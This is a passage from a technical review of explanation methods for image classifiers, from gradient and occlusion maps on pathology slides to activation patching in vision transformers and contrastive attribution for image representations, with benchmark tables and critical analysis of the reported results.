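|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node, tumour | 0.356 | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Kidney, papillary | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.116 | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| Kidney, clear cell | 0.276 | 0.729 | 0.635 | 0.776 | 0.536 | 0.442 | 0.547 |
| Kidney, chromophobe | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.209 | 0.113 | 0.207 | 0.221 |
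| Lung, adenocarcinoma | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0.312 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.281 |
| Lung, squamous cell | 0.200 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.603 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.759 |

CIG has the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its lead is large for squamous cell lung cancer but small elsewhere (0.003 on lymph nodes with the MLP, for example). Results also vary widely between slides, with a spread of ±0.166 for CIG and ±0.261 for IG on lymph nodes with CLAM. The paper reports no significance tests.

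For papillary and chromophobe kidney cancer, even CIG scores only about 0.2. The classifier was therefore wrong at most steps, and probably predicted the correct class only after most of the slide was restored. No method found a small group of patches sufficient for a correct prediction for either cancer.

It's unclear how much the opposite-class tissue contributes. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, scored within 0.01 of IG in all 12 comparisons. On lymph nodes with CLAM, CIG scored 0.950 with opposite-class tissue, 0.944 with zeros and 0.943 with the dataset average. IG scored 0.891 with opposite-class tissue, so nearly all of CIG's lead in this test comes from the squared distance. That distance may help because it contrasts the classes.

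The choice of encoder also affects the scores. The results in the table use ResNet-50, a general-purpose encoder. With CONCH, an encoder trained on pathology images, CIG scored 0.942 on lymph nodes with CLAM, against 0.939 for both IG and the plain gradient. With the MLP, all three scored 0.986.

### What the test favours

The test starts with opposite-class patches, the same kind of tissue that CIG uses as its reference, and replaces them with the slide's patches. A map made with that reference estimates the effect of this replacement, while a map made with zeros estimates the effect of a different change. This gives opposite-class references an advantage, so their lead of 0.006 over zeros is weak evidence that they are better. The advantage doesn't explain CIG's lead over IG, because both used the same reference tissue.

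The test also rewards finding a few decisive patches over finding the whole tumour. If a slide contains 200 tumour patches and the classifier needs only one to predict tumour, a map that ranks one of them first and the other 199 last would get a perfect MIL-AIC. Vu and colleagues chose the closely spaced early steps because predictions can change after a few patches. They also excluded normal slides from the lymph-node test, since a normal slide would start with tumour patches and the prediction would change only once nearly all of them were gone. CAMELYON16 includes tumour outlines that could be used to measure how much of each tumour a map finds, but the paper compares the maps with them only by eye.

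Patch scores can also be tested without replacement tissue, by removing patches from the bag, because the second network accepts bags of any size. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues remove 1% of the patches at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measure the area between the two prediction curves. They argue that this avoids unfamiliar inputs, but a bag missing most of its tissue may still be unlike the slides used in training.

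Across 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and second network, three methods did best: running the network on each patch alone, IG, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network. They clearly beat attention weights and two simpler gradient methods. The benchmark doesn't include CIG, but IG's lead over simple gradients there contrasts with their near tie on MIL-AIC in the CIG experiments. Those experiments used absolute values, which may explain some of the difference because they prevent a ranking from placing evidence against the class last.

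Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTER*, show that which method wins a test can depend on the test's reference. They studied systems that first narrow a slide to a pool of candidate patches and then select a few as the explanation. A test can compare the prediction from those few patches with a reference, which here is another prediction rather than tissue, made from either the whole slide or the pool. Of 15 comparisons between two ways to choose the pool, six had a clear winner under both references, and in four of those six the winner changed with the reference.

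### Faster maps of large images

CIG computes 50 gradients through the second network, but the encoder runs only once per patch. Methods that alter the pixels can take much longer. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) timed five methods on a prostate slide cut into 1,499 patches. Its classifier labels each patch separately and was trained on cancer outlines drawn by pathologists, so it doesn't use bags. The three methods with "CAM" in their names are relatives of Grad-CAM.

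| Method | Minutes per slide | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.99 | 1,084 |
| GradCAM++ | 2.19 | 1,578 |
| HiResCAM | 2.20 | 1,578 |
| LRP | 2.98 | 2,476 |
| Occlusion | 26.87 | 36,308 |

Krebs and colleagues cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours by replacing occlusion with their own version of HiResCAM. They tested the maps' faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels, and the classifier's score fell further with all three CAM methods than with occlusion. They preferred HiResCAM partly because its maps agreed closely with the occlusion maps, which earlier work had found useful to pathologists. A pathologist who reviewed the new maps without seeing the occlusion maps judged that both CAM and HiResCAM found the cancer patterns, but that HiResCAM wrongly marked many more areas than CAM did.

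These fast methods need access to the network's internal layers. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) reduces the computation needed for occlusion without that access. Its method, WaFR, divides the slide into a 4-by-4 grid and replaces each square in turn with a coarse version that keeps only average colours. It then splits a square into four if replacing it lowers the tumour logit by more than a quarter of the largest drop at that level. The search continues down to single patches. WaFR uses another 127 runs, with random combinations of squares, to rank the areas that the search did not refine.

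If the search splits at most $k$ squares at each of $\ell$ levels, it needs at most $18 + 4k\ell$ runs of the classifier on a slide. Doubling the slide's width and height adds one level, or at most $4k$ runs, while occlusion with fixed-size patches would need four times as many runs as before. WaFR used a median of 176 runs per whole slide, including the random ones.

The next table compares Contrastive Integrated Gradients with other methods on the CAMELYON16 tumour slides. RISE and HSIC estimate importance from random masks, and h-Shap repeatedly splits the image and computes Shapley values. AUROC is the chance that a tumour patch scores higher than a nearby patch without tumour. The times come from five other slides and include running the encoder again on altered patches.

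| Method | Median runs | Median time | AUROC | Slides where the top patch is tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, coarse grid | 50 | 5.2 minutes | 0.624 | 12% |
| RISE | 256 | 17 minutes | 0.638 | 2% |
| HSIC | 4,096 | 4.3 hours | 0.796 | 18% |
| h-Shap | 24,151 | 19 hours | 0.917 | 2% |
| WaFR | 178 | 16 minutes | 0.949 | 89% |

WaFR takes about one second per slide if the features of both the original and the replaced patches are already stored. Methods with access to the classifier's internals can do better. Grad-CAM located tumours more accurately, and on a second classifier the attention weights had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.939 for WaFR.

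The reference also affects these results. A patch reduced to average colours usually fails the classifier's check for tissue, so the classifier drops it from the bag. When Danese and colleagues kept such patches in the bag, WaFR's AUROC changed by only 0.002, but occlusion maps changed far more. On one slide, the new patch ranking had a correlation of −0.594 with the old one, so replacing patches with featureless colour can partly reverse the ranking obtained by removing them.

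WaFR can also miss tumours when a slide contains several. If any one tumour is enough for a positive prediction, replacing one hardly changes the output, and the search moves on. Of the 45 slides used to measure AUROC, 41 contained more than one separate tumour area. On average, the top 5% of WaFR's patches reached 52% of these areas, compared with 14% to 39% for the other methods that alter the image. CIG is less prone to this problem because it changes all the patches together, so the attribution can be spread across several tumours.

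## A blank image and the full image as two contexts

Covering one tumour at a time, as WaFR does, can miss tumours on slides that contain several. The reverse test could find each of them: start with a blank slide, add one tumour and check whether the classifier now predicts cancer. Removing a patch from the full image measures whether the prediction needs it. Putting the patch into a blank image measures whether it is enough by itself. If $x_0$ is the blank image, the two scores are

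$$\text{Rem}_P = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow x_0}), \qquad \text{Ins}_P = p_c\big((x_0)_{P \leftarrow x}\big) - p_c(x_0)$$

The removal score is ordinary occlusion. Both the removal and insertion scores are cases of $D$, with the blank and the patch's own content as the two references. They differ in what surrounds the patch, which is the rest of the photograph for removal and a blank image for insertion.

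Philosophers and statisticians call this distinction necessity and sufficiency. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines a sufficient but unnecessary cause as one that is enough to produce the output, although the output can also occur without it. A necessary but insufficient cause is required for the output but does not guarantee it.

### Two patches and the Shapley value

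Take an image with only two patches and a class probability of 0.9 when both are visible and 0.1 when neither is. What happens with one visible patch depends on the classifier. The table gives three possibilities, and the scores are the same for either patch:

| Quantity | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed | Each patch adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with one patch visible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
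| Removal score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Insertion score | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Insertion minus removal | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Occlusion misses both patches in the first column, as it did for the toy classifier that outputs the larger of two inputs, and insertion misses both in the second. The average is 0.4 in every column, so it does not show how the patches interact. The difference does, because it is positive when the patch and its surroundings duplicate each other's evidence and negative when they depend on each other.

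The average is also the patch's Shapley value, its contribution averaged over every order of adding the patches. The general formula comes from game theory, where players take the place of patches. For $n$ players, with $v(S)$ the total that a group $S$ achieves, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

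Here $|S|$ is the number of players in the group. Two patches can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The first patch goes onto a blank image and receives its insertion score, while the second completes the image and receives its removal score. The two Shapley values sum to 0.8, the difference in score between the photograph and the blank image.

With more than two patches, the average of insertion and removal is no longer the Shapley value for the whole game, because a patch can also join a partly visible image. The Shapley formula gives the blank context and the full context a weight of $1/n$ each. On a 14-by-14 grid, that is about 1% of the total weight for the two together, and the rest goes to partly visible contexts. The average is still a Shapley value if the rest of the image counts as a single player.

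Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, draw separate maps for necessity and sufficiency. Their method explains convolutional networks by removing or keeping their internal filters, or the image regions those filters respond to. In a photograph of a gull, the method marked the lower wing as necessary and the head as sufficient. For a dog sled, it marked the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient.

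Both maps use weights from the Shapley formula. If the formula ran over all the filters, the maps would be identical, because removing a filter from a group is the reverse of adding it to the filters that remain, and an average over every order includes both directions equally. The maps can differ because each covers only a shortlist of filters. The necessity map covers the filters that matter most when removed and leaves all the others active, while the sufficiency map covers those that matter most when kept and switches all the others off.

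### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

When several patches carry the same evidence, searching for sets of pixels is more informative than scoring one patch at a time. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) call a set sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output nearly unchanged, and necessary if removing it brings the output close to the output for an uninformative reference.

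They searched for small sets of both kinds in brain scans that a ResNet18 had classified as showing bleeding. In their examples, the sufficient sets covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The necessary sets covered at least part of every haemorrhage, because any one left visible could support the prediction. Integrated Gradients and three other common methods often found sufficient sets in these scans, but none found necessary ones.

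The reference in this experiment was the average scan, for which the network still output about 0.64. If the output is a probability, removing every haemorrhage can lower it by at most about 0.36, so a removal score that looks small may be close to the largest possible.

The reference also affects which pixels count as necessary. In a second experiment, on photographs of smiling celebrities, Bharti and colleagues filled the removed areas with generated content. The mouth was sufficient for "smiling" but not necessary, because when they removed it, the generator drew another smile to match the rest of the face. The necessary set included the mouth, dimples and eyes, and when they removed all of these, about half of the generated faces no longer smiled. If they had covered the mouth with a grey square instead, no new smile would have appeared, and the mouth might have counted as necessary.

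Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define the sets by the predicted class instead of the probability:

- A sufficient set is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class when everything else is masked.
- A necessary set is a minimal set whose masking changes the class.
- A complete set is a minimal set that does both. The term is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

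In the two-patch example where either patch is enough, each patch is a sufficient set and the pair is the only necessary set. Where both are needed, the pair is the only sufficient set and each patch is a necessary set. The complete set is the pair in both cases, so, like the average, it doesn't distinguish them. Real photographs can also have more than one sufficient set. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows an image that ResNet50 classifies as a racket, with three minimal sets that are each sufficient for that class.

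Finding exact sets is computationally intractable, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. Their program ranks the pixels by estimated causal influence. Starting from the top of the ranking, it adds each pixel to a blank image and masks the same pixel in the photograph. It stops when the network assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. This takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50. Averaged over three networks and three datasets, the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, and complete sets that also reproduced the original confidence covered about 53%.

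### When more of the photograph changes the class

Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers are not monotonic, which means that a set of pixels sufficient for a class can stop being sufficient as more of the photograph becomes visible. ResNet50 classifies one of their photographs as a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of the photograph's pixels on a blank background is enough for that class. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the prediction to a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the prediction is "ladybug" again.

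For a monotonic classifier, a sufficient set and a necessary set always overlap. If they didn't, masking only the necessary set would, by definition, change the class. But the sufficient set would still be fully visible, so a monotonic classifier would have to keep the class, which is a contradiction. Without monotonicity, the two sets can have no pixels in common, so a map of what is enough and a map of what is needed may mark entirely different parts of the image.

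A photograph of a washbasin shows that the same pixels can have opposite effects in different contexts. ResNet50 classifies the whole photograph with a confidence of 0.6 and a complete set of its pixels with a confidence of 0.757. Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible to bring the confidence down to 0.6. The added pixels lower the confidence when shown with the complete set, but the network also classifies them as a washbasin when they are shown alone on a blank background.

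The washbasin's sufficient set had a confidence of only 0.04, but "washbasin" was still the top class out of 1,000. The set therefore passes the class-based test, although its probability-based insertion score would be at most 0.04. For this reason, Kelly and Chockler allow the definition to include a minimum confidence.

### Activation patching and CAAP

Inserting a single patch of pixels into a blank image often gives the classifier very little information. A square of brown fur may be good evidence for "dog" beside an ear and a snout, but on a white background it could be almost anything. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues try to solve this with CAAP (*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, 2026), which inserts the network's internal representation of the patch instead of its pixels.

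The general technique is called activation patching and comes from research on how language models work internally. It stores a network's activations, the values it computes, on one input and writes some of them into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Copying activations from the intact input into the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the model's behaviour. Copying from the corrupted input into the intact one tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. The paper's examples of two components joined by an OR or an AND match the first two columns of the two-patch table. The first direction identifies both components of an OR but neither component of an AND, and the second does the opposite.

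CAAP works in the sufficient direction and is designed for vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from the others. An extra class token collects information from all the patches, and the network reads its prediction from that token. CAAP scores a patch as follows:

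1. Run the network on the photograph and store every token's activations at every layer.
2. Do the same for a blank image, which is white by default. One blank run serves for all photographs.
3. Take the patch and its eight neighbours, a block of 3 by 3 tokens. In the blank run, replace the activations of these tokens with those from the photograph, from the first layer to two thirds of the network's depth. All other patch tokens keep their blank activations.
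4. Compute the class token afresh through the layers, and let the nine inserted tokens update normally after the last replaced layer.
5. Record the output for the class. This is the patch's score.

Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds of the depth because tokens attend more to the background after the middle layers, so each token carries less information about its own location. In the early layers, tokens from the same object increasingly attend to each other. The method uses blocks of nine tokens because single tokens often carried too little evidence and produced the worst maps. But the blocks of two adjacent patches share six of their nine tokens, which blurs the map.

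Unlike the insertion score, CAAP does not subtract the blank image's output. For a given photograph and class, that output is the same for every patch, so subtracting it would lower all scores equally and leave their order unchanged. It would, however, show whether each patch counts for or against the class. If the blank image gives the class a probability of 0.15, a patch with a score of 0.12 counts against the class and one with 0.22 counts in its favour. Without the blank image's output, a reader can see only that the second patch ranks higher.

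### Results on vision transformers

Izadi and colleagues tested CAAP on ImageNet photographs with four large vision transformers. The next table gives the insertion result minus the deletion result, in percentage points, where higher is better. The insertion test measures the class score while revealing the highest-scoring pixels first, and the deletion test measures it while covering them first. Pixel removal and pixel insertion are the plain versions of the two scores, and they also use blocks of 3 by 3 patches. Of the nine published methods compared, the best was either ViT-CX, which masks the tokens' initial values, or Libra IxG+, which uses corrected gradients.

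| Network | Pixel removal | Pixel insertion | CAAP | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 30.8 | 22.8 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 12.0 | 31.5 | 41.5 | 31.0 (Libra IxG+) |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 37.0 | 28.5 (ViT-CX) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 35.8 (Libra IxG+) |

CAAP ranks first on three of the four networks and second on DeiT3. It is also a close second on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, where a smaller transformer scored 20.3 with CAAP and 20.7 with Libra IxG+.

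The figures for pixel insertion are the paper's insertion results minus its deletion results. The paper reports smaller differences, such as 14.9 instead of 31.5 for CLIP, which don't match those results. With the corrected figures, CAAP's lead over pixel insertion shrinks from 27 points to 10 on CLIP and from 11 to 2 on DeiT3. Pixel insertion also slightly beats all nine published methods on CLIP and DINOv2, so part of CAAP's success seems to come simply from using a blank context.

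A second group of tests compares the maps with outlines of the object. The pointing game records how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, in per cent:

| Network | Pixel removal | Pixel insertion | CAAP | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 45.3 | 52.3 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 57.8 | 62.5 | 82.8 | 70.3 |

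CAAP was far ahead on three networks but last in the table on DINOv2. Two other methods also separated the background from the object slightly better than CAAP on DINOv2, though CAAP was best at finding the object's pixels. On the smaller ViT-B/16, ViT-CX scored slightly higher than CAAP in the pointing game (67.2 against 65.6).

The paper gives a sample of 500 images per dataset, but CAAP's four pointing-game results cannot come from 500 images. All four match whole numbers of hits out of 128 images, as do the reported margins of about 4 points. If the sample was 128 images, CAAP would trail the best published method on DINOv2 by five images.

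The way CAAP's settings were chosen may also have helped it. Izadi and colleagues compared depths and neighbourhood sizes on the same images they used to compare CAAP with other methods, and kept settings that did well, such as the two-thirds depth. This gives CAAP an advantage over methods whose settings they didn't tune on those images.

The choice of blank made little difference to each network's insertion and deletion results, whether it was black, white, the dataset's average colour, random noise or blurred noise. Pointing game results varied somewhat more. One likely reason for CAAP's stability is that a blank that favours the class raises every patch's score, which doesn't affect the ranking. The inserted activations also come from the photograph, so they are the same for every blank.

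Which context works better seems to depend on the type of network. Pixel insertion beat pixel removal on all four transformers, but removal beat insertion on all four convolutional networks in a further test. Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers are better at handling unfamiliar images, such as a lone patch on white. On ResNet-50, insertion scored 33.5, removal 47.5, and a version of CAAP only slightly more, at 49.2. In their tables, CAAP's insertion minus deletion is higher on the convolutional networks (42.1 to 49.2) than on the transformers (30.8 to 41.5), although they write that this measure is much smaller on convolutional networks.

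### A token contains more than its patch

CAAP's main weakness comes from the attention it relies on. By the middle layers, a token has taken in information from other patches, so its score doesn't measure only the effect of its own pixels. Suppose a classifier needs both a beak and a crown to recognise a bird. Inserting the beak's pixels into a blank image leaves the probability at 0.1. But if an early layer has copied information about the crown into the beak's token, inserting that token can raise the probability to 0.9. The map then shows the beak as sufficient, although its pixels are not.

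Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same effect with an imagined language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One part of the model copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Inserting that neuron's activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", even though the input contains neither "Nobel" nor "Peace", because the activation already reflects what the earlier layers computed from the original words.

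An experiment on a vision transformer trained to count objects shows that an image token can carry information about other parts of the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) takes the middle-layer token of an object from an image with two objects and inserts it at the same object's position in an image with one. The predicted count changes from 1 to 2. The one-object image already contained that object, so the token must have carried information about the rest of the two-object image.

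CAAP's localisation results suggest that much of the borrowed information stays within the object. If tokens mostly carried evidence from elsewhere, background patches would score highly, but CAAP separated objects from their backgrounds better than pixel insertion did on all four transformers. However, comparing a map with the object's outline can't reveal borrowing inside the object. If a classifier relies only on a bird's beak and attention spreads that evidence to the wings, CAAP may highlight the whole bird, which would match the bird's outline better than an accurate map of the beak. Izadi and colleagues count compact maps that cover the object as an advantage, but these maps may partly show where the network has copied its evidence.

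In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an intervention on activations supports a claim about its effect under the tested conditions, but does not by itself identify a unique mechanism. For CAAP, the supported claim is that inserting these nine tokens into a blank run produces this class score. A claim about the pixels needs another experiment, such as blanking the patch in the photograph, running the network again and inserting the new tokens from the same position. If the score hardly changes, the evidence came from elsewhere in the image.

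CAAP also doesn't test whether a patch is necessary. Writing blank activations into the photograph's run would test whether the prediction needs a patch's tokens, but redundancy can mask a patch's contribution there too. Heimersheim and Nanda report that disabling one component of a language model can lead others to partly compensate. In one study, the other components made up for about 70% of the loss, so removal showed only about 30% of the component's original effect. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP does not fully capture how patches interact. Reporting a removal score beside each CAAP score would show some of these interactions, provided both scores use the same tokens and layers and the blank image's output is subtracted from the CAAP score.

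## Two groups of example images as references

CAAP and the methods before it explain a classifier's output for a class, but many image networks have no class outputs. They learn from unlabelled images and turn each image into a representation, a list of numbers that usually mean nothing to a person individually. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, therefore use two groups of example images to define an output to explain. The corpus contains examples of what the user is asking about, such as dogs, and the foil contains examples to compare them with, such as cats. Neither group supplies content for the patches.

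### Similarity to a corpus and a foil

The method, COCOA, measures how similar two images are by the cosine of the angle between their representations $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$s(x, x') = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x')\|}$$

COCOA explains the image's average similarity to the corpus $C$ minus its average similarity to the foil $F$:

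$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{v \in F} s(x, v)$$

Since $\gamma$ is a single number, any method that explains a class score can explain it. Occlusion gives a patch the score $\gamma(x) - \gamma(x_{P \leftarrow r})$. Integrated Gradients (IG) uses the gradient of $\gamma$ instead of the gradient of the logit. Both still need a reference image, and Lin and colleagues use a blurred copy of the original. COCOA therefore has three references, the two groups of example images and the blurred copy, and the blurred copy still favours fine detail.

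Suppose a photograph of a dog has an average similarity of 0.8 to a dog corpus and 0.5 to a cat foil. The table shows what happens when occlusion removes one of three patches:

| Patch removed | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to cats | $\gamma$ | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Snout | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Collar | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

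The contrast highlights the snout but not the fur, although removing either one lowers the similarity to dogs by the same 0.2. Fur doesn't separate the two groups, just as roundness doesn't separate apples from oranges. The collar gets the same score as the snout, but because removing it makes the photograph look more like a cat. Reporting the two changes in similarity beside the score would distinguish all three cases.

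Lin and colleagues also show that $\gamma$ depends on each group only through an average:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|} \cdot \left( \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{f(c)}{\|f(c)\|} - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{v \in F} \frac{f(v)}{\|f(v)\|} \right)$$

The term in brackets is a fixed direction that points towards the corpus and away from the foil. Averaging each group removes any variety within it. If half the corpus is spaniels and half is poodles, a patch that raises similarity to spaniels by 0.2 and lowers similarity to poodles by 0.2 scores zero.

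### How much the foil contributes

The experiments cover three networks. SimCLR learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, SimSiam did the same with the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and a ResNet18 classifier learned to tell normal from abnormal bone X-rays. Each corpus had 100 images of one class, and the foil had 1,500 random training images. Lin and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on the probability of the corpus's class, which a linear classifier computed from the representation.

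The next table gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves for images of the same class as the corpus. A good map has a high insertion area and a low deletion area. All the maps come from the random-mask method RISE.

| Explained quantity | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original image | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
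| Similarity to the original minus foil | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.730 | 0.534 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.840 | 0.415 |
| Random map | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

Using a corpus without a foil does no better here than comparing the image with itself, so most of the gain depends on the foil. COCOA also did best in nearly all the other combinations of network and attribution method. An exception is insertion with IG on CIFAR-10, where COCOA scored 0.386 and similarity to the original image scored 0.403.

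The corpus matters more when the image belongs to another class, such as when asking which parts of a dog photograph resemble a cat. On the X-rays, using IG, COCOA scored 0.647 on insertion, while similarity to the original scored 0.394, slightly worse than random. COCOA also scored highest on ImageNet, but the probability of the corpus's class averaged at most 0.0017, far too low for the pixels it found to change the prediction.

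This test probably suits COCOA because random training images resemble "every other class", so the direction from foil to corpus should be close to the one a linear classifier learns for that class. The random foil also contains some images of the corpus's own class, but they do little harm. If their share of the foil is $q$, $\gamma$ is multiplied by about $1 - q$ and the order of the patches stays the same.

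A more basic worry is that the cosine may not be unique, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove for some linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. Similarly, in a classifier with a linear last layer, doubling one feature and halving its weights changes the cosines but leaves every logit unchanged. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem disappears if training scales the vectors to length one. CLIP, a network that matches photographs with captions, meets this condition, but an ordinary X-ray classifier does not. In these experiments, replacing the cosine with a plain dot product made little difference, changing COCOA's insertion result with RISE on the X-rays from 0.840 to 0.844.

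### Captions as references, and class probabilities

CLIP turns photographs and captions into vectors in the same space, so captions can replace example images. Lin and colleagues used captions made of "This is a photo of a" followed by a noun. With "bee" as the corpus and "flower" as the foil, the map highlighted the bee. With mountains as the corpus and clouds as the foil, it highlighted the mountains, and swapping the two captions moved the highlight to the clouds. They showed only a handful of pictures and did not measure how well the maps locate objects.

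*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes how its classifier converts cosine similarities to class probabilities by scaling them and applying softmax. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the scale as 100. With one corpus caption and one foil caption, $100\gamma$ is therefore the difference between two logits, and COCOA is an ordinary class contrast.

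If those two captions are the only classes, $100\gamma$ is also the log-odds. As with any score on that scale, the amount by which a patch changes $\gamma$ doesn't show whether the prediction is at risk. A patch that lowers $\gamma$ by 0.02 takes the probability from 0.95 to 0.73 if $\gamma$ starts at 0.03, but leaves it above 0.999 if $\gamma$ starts at 0.10.

With many foil captions, the two measures can have opposite signs. COCOA weights every foil equally, while softmax gives most of the weight to the foils most similar to the image. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "wolf", 0.29 to "husky" and 0.15 to each of 98 other captions. Removing a patch lowers "wolf" by 0.02 and "husky" by 0.03. The average over the foils barely changes, so COCOA gives the patch a score of about +0.02 in favour of "wolf". But removing the patch also raises the classifier's probability of "wolf"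 from 0.73 to 0.88, which means the patch was lowering that probability.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mean Foils*, found that such conflicts are common in CLIP. They tested a different method, which divides a photograph into eight regions and selects the one whose masking lowers the target's score most. They kept the selected regions that overlapped the target object and whose masking lowered the target's score more than it lowered the other classes' scores on average. For 41% to 65% of these regions, masking lowered some single other class's score even more. The share was still 40% to 64% after they excluded every class annotated in the image, so other objects in the photograph explain little of this.

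The test is strict because it looks for the class with the largest drop among 19 or 79 alternatives, which may not be a serious rival in the original photograph. Requiring the other class to lose at least 0.5 logits more than the target reduced the failures to about 35% on the dataset with 79 alternatives and 12% to 14% on the one with 19. Even so, a positive score against an average foil is weak evidence that a region favours the target over its closest competitor.

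### DiffCAM: one image against a group

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses only one group of examples and compares it with the image. It builds on Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps into a heatmap. DiffCAM also adds weighted maps, but it chooses the weights without a class score.

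Let $z$ be the image's feature vector, with one number per feature map, averaged over all positions. Let $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_n$ be the same vectors for the reference images and $\hat\mu$ their mean. DiffCAM looks for the direction $w$ along which the image lies far from the group's mean while the group itself varies little:

$$J(w) = \frac{\big(w \cdot z - w \cdot \hat\mu\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w \cdot \hat z_i - w \cdot \hat\mu\big)^2}$$

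Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution, up to a scale factor, and the map $M$ follows from it:

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu), \qquad S_v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat z_i - \hat\mu)(\hat z_i - \hat\mu)^\top, \qquad M = \sum_k w^*_k A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map of the image. If the image differs from the mean by 2 in each of two uncorrelated features, and their entries in $S_v$ are 1 and 4, the weights are 2 and 0.5, so the feature that varies less across the group gets the larger weight.

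Li and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $S_v$ before inverting it. On ImageNet, they use the average vectors of the 100 most similar classes as references. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last layer, so an $S_v$ computed from 100 vectors isn't invertible without the added constant, which therefore partly determines the weights.

The motivating example for DiffCAM is a model that predicts whether a student passes a language test from reading and writing scores, relying mostly on writing. One failing student writes as well as the average passing student but reads badly. The gradient highlights writing, while DiffCAM highlights reading, where this student differs from those who pass. The example supports using references more persuasively than it supports dropping the classifier, because IG with the average passing student as its reference would also give writing a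 score of zero. IG would give reading a nonzero score only if the model used it, whereas DiffCAM would highlight reading even if the model ignored it.

The results against Grad-CAM measure how well each map covers the annotated object or abnormality. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better:

| Images | Network | Grad-CAM | DiffCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.727 | 0.741 |
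| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.726 | 0.794 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | Inception-v3 | 0.467 | 0.492 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | Inception-v3 | 0.076 | 0.093 |

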